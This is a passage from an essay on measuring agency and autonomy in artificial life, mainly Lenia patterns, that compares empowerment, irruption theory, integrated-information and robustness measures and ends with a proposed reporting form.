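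Lenia presents a more basic problem, because its patterns have no list of actions. A tester could count certain small changes at a pattern's edge as actions and certain cells as sensors. But Lenia's rule allows the pattern only one next step, so the tester would be supplying the alternatives. Empowerment would then measure what someone could achieve by steering the pattern. A remote-controlled car with a camera also has high empowerment, regardless of who controls it.

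Empowerment partly meets the objection that artificial agents only pursue goals imposed from outside. It requires no specific goal, although a designer who programs a robot to maximise it has chosen what the robot values. Empowerment does not answer the objection about constitutive autonomy. Guckelsberger and Salge claim that a system that keeps its empowerment above zero achieves organisational closure, in which its processes sustain one another and its identity. But an ordinary robot with a full battery has high empowerment and produces none of its own parts. They concede that empowerment cannot make a system's existence precarious and that their argument assumes a boundary already exists.

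### The participation criterion

All these measures assume that a mechanism could fully explain agency. Froese, Karelin and Ikegami, in *Making mind matter with irruption theory*, think that this assumption leaves ends with no role in causing behaviour. In an example they borrow, Sid climbs a hill because he wants to, but a process in his brain also triggers the climbing. If the brain process is enough to cause the climbing, his wanting to climb seems to add nothing.

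They therefore propose the participation criterion, which requires an end-directed system to be "distinguishable by measurement from one without end-directedness", at least in principle. The difference must also not consist of physical factors that already have a complete explanation of their own. They argue that two theories based on thermodynamics, including Deacon's model of linked self-organising processes, fail this criterion by construction. The chemistry specifies everything that happens in Deacon's model, so calling it end-directed makes no difference to any measurement.

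By the same reasoning, no Lenia pattern could pass. The rule and the starting grid fix every later cell value, so a goal could have no further effect on them. Adding random noise would not change this, because the program specifies where the noise comes from and how it acts.

Froese and colleagues predict that in living things end-directedness will appear as extra unpredictability in the body's processes and faster entropy production. They call these disturbances irruptions. Researchers could test this by comparing a person moving their arm to reach a cup with a machine moving the arm in the same way. Suppose the best physiological model leaves 10% of the variation in muscle activity unexplained when the machine moves the arm and 14% when the person does. Irruption theory predicts such a difference, but a better model might explain the extra 4 percentage points, and no finite series of experiments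 could rule that out. Froese and colleagues acknowledge that separating the many sources of entropy in an organism is difficult in practice.

Unpredictability by itself is also weak evidence that a system has an end. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom will decay, but the atom has no end. Froese and colleagues reply that an organism must also amplify the disturbances and respond to them in an end-directed way. A tester would then need another way to recognise an end-directed response, the task the criterion was supposed to help with.

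The criterion requires a purpose to make a measurable difference, which addresses the worry that talk of purposes is only a convenience for observers. It doesn't show that purposes do make such a difference, and it doesn't explain how a system produces or maintains itself. Enactivists need not adopt it. Barandiaran and his co-authors define agency by a system's organisation, so they can accept a fully specified mechanism as an agent.

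### Where the measures disagree

If these measures tracked a single property, they should at least rank simple systems in a similar order. Albantakis (2021) tested this in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, using small simulated agents that had evolved to follow a winding path. Each had a network of sensors, motors and up to four internal units. The symbols for "left" and "right" never changed in one version of the task, but in the other two their meanings varied, so it helped to remember them. Of 150 independently evolved agents, 97 completed all the paths, often with very different networks.

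| Measure | How it is calculated | Result among successful agents |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the agent's state after four past sensor readings are known | From recorded activity | About 0 bits with fixed symbols and 1 bit with changing ones; little variation within a task |
| The same uncertainty under intervention | From responses when the experimenter sets the states | Considerable variation within a task |
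| Integrated information, or how far the parts constrain one another as a whole | From responses to intervention | Zero for every network without loops between different units |
| Contribution of internal units to movement | From the immediate causes of each movement | Considerable variation; no correlation with the other measures of autonomy |

One agent's internal units contributed strongly to its movements, but it had low self-determination and no integrated information. Another agent's internal units contributed little, but it had higher self-determination. Which agent is more autonomous therefore depends on the measure. Albantakis concludes that a system's autonomy depends on how it does something as well as what it does. The results also suggest that "autonomy" covers several quantities, and Albantakis sorts the measures into three groups: self-determination, closure from the environment,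 and agency.

The 1 bit in the table's first row is probably the agent's memory of which symbol means "left", which it originally got from the environment. If the calculation included more past sensor readings, the bit might disappear. This is a conceptual difficulty, because an agent would then seem less autonomous the further back the tester looked, even though memory frees it from reacting only to the present.

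Different measures can rank even the live and dead states of a single cell in the Game of Life differently. Rodriguez Vergara and Husbands first applied a measure from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness. It gave a live cell 0.055 and a dead one 0.038, so the live cell had more causal power. They then developed their own measure, the distance from a completely determined next state, which was 0.33 for the live cell and 0.22 for the dead one. A smaller distance means more self-determination, so the dead cell ranked higher. The scores differ partly because the first measure also depends on how much a cell's present state reveals about its previous one.

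Measures also differ in whether they depend on a system's internal wiring. Rodriguez Vergara and Husbands' entropies, the scrambling test and empowerment depend only on which state follows which. They would therefore give Beer's glider and the program that imitates it the same scores in one-step tests, despite their different organisation. Integrated information can distinguish systems with the same behaviour, because it depends on how their parts affect one another. But it doesn't measure whether those parts produce each other, and Albantakis's agents had fixed networks that didn't have to maintain themselves.

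The glider would be good for comparing all these measures because Beer has already recorded its responses. A tester could add the two-by-two block as a control. Any measure that ranked the block above the glider would be a poor guide to agency, even if it measured independence from the environment well.

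## Moving from scores to a degree of agency

A robustness score can measure a degree of agency only if agency comes in degrees and the score rises with it. In their *Science Advances* article, Hamon and colleagues suggest that agency may be a continuum because it takes so many forms. They cite the biologist Michael Levin's framework, in which the core feature of a self is the ability to pursue goals, so even a network of genes might qualify as a self. They also cite work that distinguishes metabolic agency, in which an organism builds itself and interacts with its environment through the same processes, from neural agency, in which a nervous system works partly independently of the metabolism that keeps it alive.

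These sources do little to support the second condition. Levin's continuum concerns the pursuit of goals, and metabolic and neural agency differ in kind rather than amount. A bacterium and a bee could survive the same share of disturbances and still differ greatly in their pursuit of goals and their kind of agency.

### Graded behaviour and all-or-nothing identity

Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, reviewed how artificial life researchers use the word "autonomy" and found two main approaches. Researchers concerned with behavioural autonomy judge a system by what it does. Some engineers call a robot autonomous if it carries its own power supply and computer, others if it satisfies goals, and others if it performs its tasks reliably in varied conditions. Researchers concerned with constitutive autonomy ask whether a system produces its own identity. By this standard an ordinary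 robot isn't autonomous, however well it performs, because its existence as a unit doesn't depend on its activity.

Behavioural autonomy comes in degrees, although Froese and colleagues admit that researchers often leave terms such as "stability" and "flexibility" undefined. One index of stability they mention is the time a system takes to return to its usual state. By this measure, a Lenia pattern that regains its form in 20 steps would be more stable than one that needs 200, even if both survive every run. Robustness scores are another reasonable measure of behavioural autonomy.

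Varela thought that constitutive autonomy, at least in the form of autopoiesis, does not come in degrees. In a 1979 book he wrote, "Either a system is an autopoietic system or it is not". If he was right, a score can show that one pattern is more robust than another, but not that it produces itself to a greater degree.

Froese and colleagues describe two ways to treat constitutive autonomy as a matter of degree too. Mark Bickhard holds that an autonomous system actively contributes to its own persistence, and that these contributions differ in kind and degree. Barandiaran and Moreno (2006) count constraints, which are structures that channel a process, as a membrane channels the movement of molecules. Self-organisation appears when a system's small-scale activity generates at least one large-scale constraint, and autonomy increases as the system generates more. A hurricane generates its own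 circulation, while a cell makes a membrane, enzymes and much else.

The robustness score doesn't measure constitutive autonomy on either view. On Bickhard's view, a tester would need to know how much a pattern's own activity contributed to its survival, and a pattern that hardly ever hits a disk can survive without contributing much. On Barandiaran and Moreno's view, the tester would have to count the constraints that the pattern generates. This excludes the kernels, growth functions and obstacle rule, because the experimenter supplies them. The pattern's shape might qualify, since it determines where matter can grow next. But a fragile pattern also has a shape, so a pattern that scores 0.50 for robustness could generate as many constraints as one that scores 0.98.

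Froese and colleagues propose treating behavioural and constitutive autonomy as two dimensions of one continuum. A warehouse robot would then score high on behavioural autonomy and near zero on constitutive autonomy, and a bacterium that lives passively inside an insect would score roughly the reverse. Combining the two scores into a single "degree of agency" would require a rule for weighting them against each other, and nobody has proposed one.

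### How the weights decide the ranking

The same difficulty arises within behavioural autonomy, because patterns can be robust in different ways. Hamon and colleagues report their generalisation scores separately, but a single degree of agency would require combining them. Two of their tests show what can go wrong. The ten fastest goal-directed patterns do better against disks that move at 1 cell per step, and the hand-found ones do better with update noise of size 1 in every cell. If noise carries a share $w$ of the total weight, the two groups' average scores tie when

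$$0.97(1-w) + 0.32w = 0.02(1-w) + 0.70w,$$

which gives $w = 0.95/1.33$, or about 0.71. With equal weights, the goal-directed patterns win by 0.65 to 0.36. If noise carries 80% of the weight, the hand-found patterns win by 0.56 to 0.45.

The break-even point also depends on which tests represent each type of disturbance. Hamon and colleagues reported the scores used in these calculations but did not combine them in these ways.

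| What is combined | Goal-directed patterns | Hand-found patterns | Weight on noise at which they tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| One speed of obstacle and one level of noise | 0.97 and 0.32 | 0.02 and 0.70 | 71% |
| Averages over all obstacle speeds and all sizes of update noise | 0.80 and 0.46 | 0.25 and 0.74 | 66% |
| Averages over all obstacle speeds and all shares of noisy cells | 0.80 and 0.73 | 0.25 and 0.82 | 86% |

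Even when all 45 tests get equal weight, the average depends on which families of tests the researchers included. With every family included, the goal-directed patterns average 0.88, the hand-found ones 0.78 and those from random search 0.75. Without the families for moving obstacles and for the size of the starting noise, the hand-found patterns come out slightly ahead of the goal-directed ones, at 0.89 to 0.88. A difference of 0.01 between groups of ten patterns means little, but removing these families eliminates the goal-directed patterns' lead of 0.10.

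A biologist could try to weight each hazard by how often an animal meets it in the wild. Lenia patterns have no natural habitat, because the tester creates every environment they meet. Someone who wants patterns for a noisy simulation has a good reason to give noise most of the weight, but the result then measures suitability for that purpose.

We can rank one group above another without weighting the tests if it does at least as well on every test and better on some. None of the three groups meets this condition against either of the others. The scores therefore support specific comparisons, such as which group is more robust to moving disks, but not an overall ranking.

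### Orbium among disks and hidden regions

The same pattern can look fragile in one study and sturdy in another. Orbium often dies when it hits the disks in Hamon and colleagues' study, but when Cool and colleagues tested four patterns among hidden regions, Orbium survived longest on average.

These results are compatible. Lasting longest of four patterns is a relative result, and one of the other three died almost whenever it met a hidden region. The disturbances also differ. Orbium can start to turn before a hidden region reaches its core, whereas a disk acts only at close range. The two groups also used different survival rules, and Cool and colleagues enlarged their patterns to a higher resolution.

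A tester could find out which of these differences matters by running the same enlarged Orbium in both kinds of environment and applying both survival rules to every run. Whatever the explanation, replacing the disks with hidden regions seems unlikely to make Orbium more of an agent.

### A profile instead of a single score

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, propose reporting several measurements side by side. They reject the idea that robust self-stabilisation is enough for agency, because flames and thermostats also show stable behaviour. Their theory, which is mainly about living things, separates four conditions:

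- Autonomy means that a system produces and maintains the constraints it needs to continue.
- Goal-directedness means that its organisation steers it towards states in which it can survive.
- Agency means that it adjusts its exchange with the environment using internal processes that anticipate possible futures.
- Open-endedness means that it can change which features of the world matter to it and what it can do about them.

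The conditions form a partial order, so some systems can't be ranked against each other. For example, a chemical system that reproduces without anticipating anything need not rank above or below a machine that predicts well but doesn't maintain itself. López-Díaz and Gershenson define six metrics and state that their aim is not to assign "a single agency score".

**The Semantic Closure Index (SCI)** measures how far a system makes its own interpreters, the parts that connect a signal to a response. A receptor that changes how a bacterium swims when sugar binds to it is an interpreter. Each interpreter $i$ has a weight $W_i$ for its importance to survival:

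$$\text{SCI} = \frac{\sum_i W_i\, m_i\, f_i}{\sum_i W_i}$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if the system's own processes maintain the interpreter, and $f_i$ is 1 if disturbing the interpreter disrupts the response. Each is 0 otherwise. If a system has three working interpreters with weights 5, 3 and 2, and the experimenter supplies only the one with weight 2, its SCI is 0.8. In Lenia, the result depends on what counts as an interpreter. The kernels connect surroundings to growth, but the experimenter supplies them, so if they are the only interpreters, SCI is 0. If the pattern's edge counts instead, because its deformation leads to a turn, SCI could be close to 1.

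**Measurement–Control Complementarity (MCC)** measures how closely sensing and acting depend on each other. It takes the information that present sensing $S$ gives about later action $A$, and the information that present action gives about later sensing, and averages the two:

$$\text{MCC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[ I(S_t; A_{t+\Delta} \mid M_t, V_t) + I(A_t; S_{t+\Delta} \mid M_t, V_t) \right]$$

$M$ is the system's internal state, $V$ is its viability and $\Delta$ is the delay. López-Díaz and Gershenson accept that engineered control systems can score highly on MCC, so a high score alone is weak evidence of agency.

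**The Anticipatory Modulation Index (AMI)** asks whether a system's internal state helps to predict its actions once the observer already knows its sensing, its environment $E$, its viability and its history $H$. With $L$ as the prediction error,

$$\text{AMI} = L(A_t \mid S_t, E_t, H_t, V_t) - L(A_t \mid S_t, E_t, H_t, V_t, M_t).$$

If an observer wrongly predicts 30% of a slime mould's movements without knowing about its internal chemical rhythms, and 20% after taking them into account, AMI is 0.10. Because prediction alone doesn't establish a cause, López-Díaz and Gershenson recommend reporting two numbers: how much the internal variables improve predictions of future viability, and how much disrupting those variables impairs the actions that support viability. A weakness of the original formula is that the result depends on how much history the observer includes. Lenia's rule is deterministic,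 so an observer with a complete record of one earlier grid could predict every later action, and AMI would be 0 for any pattern.

The **Affordance Reconstruction Rate (ARR)** is the number of new links between sensing and acting that a system acquires per unit of time. A link counts only if it was absent before, appears reliably in repeated trials, depends on changes that the system maintains, and expands or reorganises what the system can do while it remains viable. These conditions prevent a system that is merely breaking down from scoring well. A Lenia pattern that always regains the same form would probably score 0.

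**Syntactic Open-endedness (SO)** tests whether a system keeps producing novelty beyond what a fixed, finite description can generate. A Lenia run should fail, because its rule and starting grid are such a description. Researchers disagree about what open-endedness is. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) distinguishes conceptions based on variety from those based on complexity but does not settle the dispute.

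**Viability-Corrected Skill Acquisition (VCSA)** adapts a measure of intelligence by the AI researcher François Chollet. It divides the improvement in performance that a system achieves while staying viable by what the improvement cost:

$$\text{VCSA} = \frac{\Delta P_{\text{viable}}}{\epsilon + \sum_j \lambda_j \tilde C_j}$$

The terms $\tilde C_j$ measure the data, energy, development and time required, each relative to a baseline chosen in advance. The weights $\lambda_j$ add up to 1, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. If performance rises by 0.3 and the weighted sum of the $\tilde C_j$ is 0.6, VCSA is about 0.5. It would be 0 for a Lenia pattern that performs no better in its fifth collision than in its first.

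In this scheme, SCI mainly provides evidence of autonomy, and agency requires SCI, MCC and AMI together. ARR and SO provide evidence of open-endedness, while VCSA measures intelligence. Goal-directedness has no formula of its own. A system gives evidence of it by compensating for disturbances in ways that favour its survival, so a robustness score fits best here. López-Díaz and Gershenson add that merely relaxing to equilibrium doesn't count, so a tester would still need the ball in the bowl as a control.

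### What is measured and what is proposed

López-Díaz and Gershenson report no measurements. SO is the only metric they describe as already tested, in separate work. For the others, they give formulas and a table of expectations for five kinds of system, including slime moulds, nervous systems and xenobots (small constructs built from living cells). For example, they expect non-living vesicles that grow and reproduce to have low semantic closure and weak anticipation. They would conclude that the metrics are too permissive if these vesicles scored as strongly agentive.

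This is a sensible way to calibrate an instrument, but it relies on agreement about the test cases. Most people will accept that the vesicles aren't agents. There is no such agreement about Lenia patterns, so metrics adjusted to match expectations about other systems could show only that a pattern resembles one group of those systems more than another.

The profile also leaves some arbitrary choices, since SCI and VCSA both contain weights. López-Díaz and Gershenson reduce the problem by asking researchers to publish the separate costs beside VCSA and to list the evidence for each constraint instead of adding it up. A reader who disagrees with the weights can then recalculate the result.

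### Whether the word "agency" adds anything

Even a good profile might not need the word "agency". DiFrisco and Gawne argued in 2024 that biological agency is "a concept without a research program". In their view, natural selection explains why organisms are goal-directed, ordinary mechanisms explain how they respond to circumstances, and agency is a psychological idea that people extend to things without minds. They also object that a goal can't explain a system's behaviour if the only evidence for the goal is the outcome of that behaviour.

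The science writer Philip Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, replies that it is a category error to treat agency as a rival to mechanistic explanation. He thinks agency is a phenomenon that mechanisms produce. Scientists can describe photosynthesis as light absorption, electron transfer and so on, but nobody concludes that photosynthesis is unreal or that the word is useless. Natural selection can explain why foxes chase hares, but it doesn't predict which way a particular hare will turn, or whether a hungry fox will decide that the chase isn't worth the effort. A theory of agency could address how organisms in general set goals and resolve conflicts between them.

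Ball accepts that the circularity objection is a good one. He answers that the fox's pursuit has detectable mechanisms, such as decision-making circuits in its brain, whether or not it catches the hare. This answer works well for foxes, but the comparison with photosynthesis is less convincing for simpler systems. Researchers agree on what photosynthesis is, whereas DiFrisco and Gawne doubt that foxes and viruses share any single phenomenon called agency.

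A robustness score is especially vulnerable to the circularity objection because it records only outcomes. If a tester infers that a pattern is an agent because it survives, and then says that it survives because it is an agent, the second statement explains nothing. A simple check is to replace "agent" with "robust moving pattern" and see whether any prediction is lost. No prediction is lost for Hamon and colleagues' survival scores. The word "agent" would be more useful if it led someone to predict, correctly, that a damaged pattern stays farther from disks than an intact one.

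López-Díaz and Gershenson respond to DiFrisco and Gawne by saying what agency adds, namely that the system itself produces and revises the links between its sensing and its actions. This claim is an improvement because it is specific enough to be proved wrong. It will become a full research programme once people have measured the metrics on real systems.

### A reporting form

In the meantime, testers can publish the choices behind a score and limit their claims accordingly. The form below covers the ten fastest goal-directed patterns in Hamon and colleagues' study. The last column lists evidence that would support a stronger claim.

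| Item | Entry for the Lenia patterns | Evidence that would support more |
|---|---|---|
| System | Ten patterns, each under its own rule on a 256-by-256 grid, chosen for speed from those that scored above 0.95 | Retests with smaller time steps and higher numerical precision |
| Survival rule | One compact blob after 2,000 steps, with its mass inside set limits; no comparison with the original form | A resemblance test, and a count of each outcome |
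| Perturbations | 50 runs among still disks like those in the search, then 45 tests of ten runs each, mostly under new conditions | Changes of rule or scale that begin after the pattern has formed |
| Controls | Patterns from random search and earlier papers; a search without obstacles | Unchanging patterns exposed to the same disks |
| Evidence of regulation | Patterns turn and regrow after an experimenter erases part of them; no counts | Tests that vary the pattern's condition, and tests that cancel its turns |
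| Source of the norm | The researchers, who wrote the survival rule and the search objective | A limit of viability derived from the pattern's own processes, and behaviour that depends on how close the limit is |
| Permitted claim | The patterns nearly always stay compact and stable among still disks and disks moving at up to 1 cell per step | A claim that the patterns regulate themselves, if the tests of regulation succeed |

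We can compare a pattern with other patterns as long as we name the test. We can't assign it a degree of agency, because we have too little evidence about regulation and the source of the norm.

An enactivist and a follower of Maturana could agree on every entry in the middle column and still disagree about whether the missing evidence on norms could ever exist.
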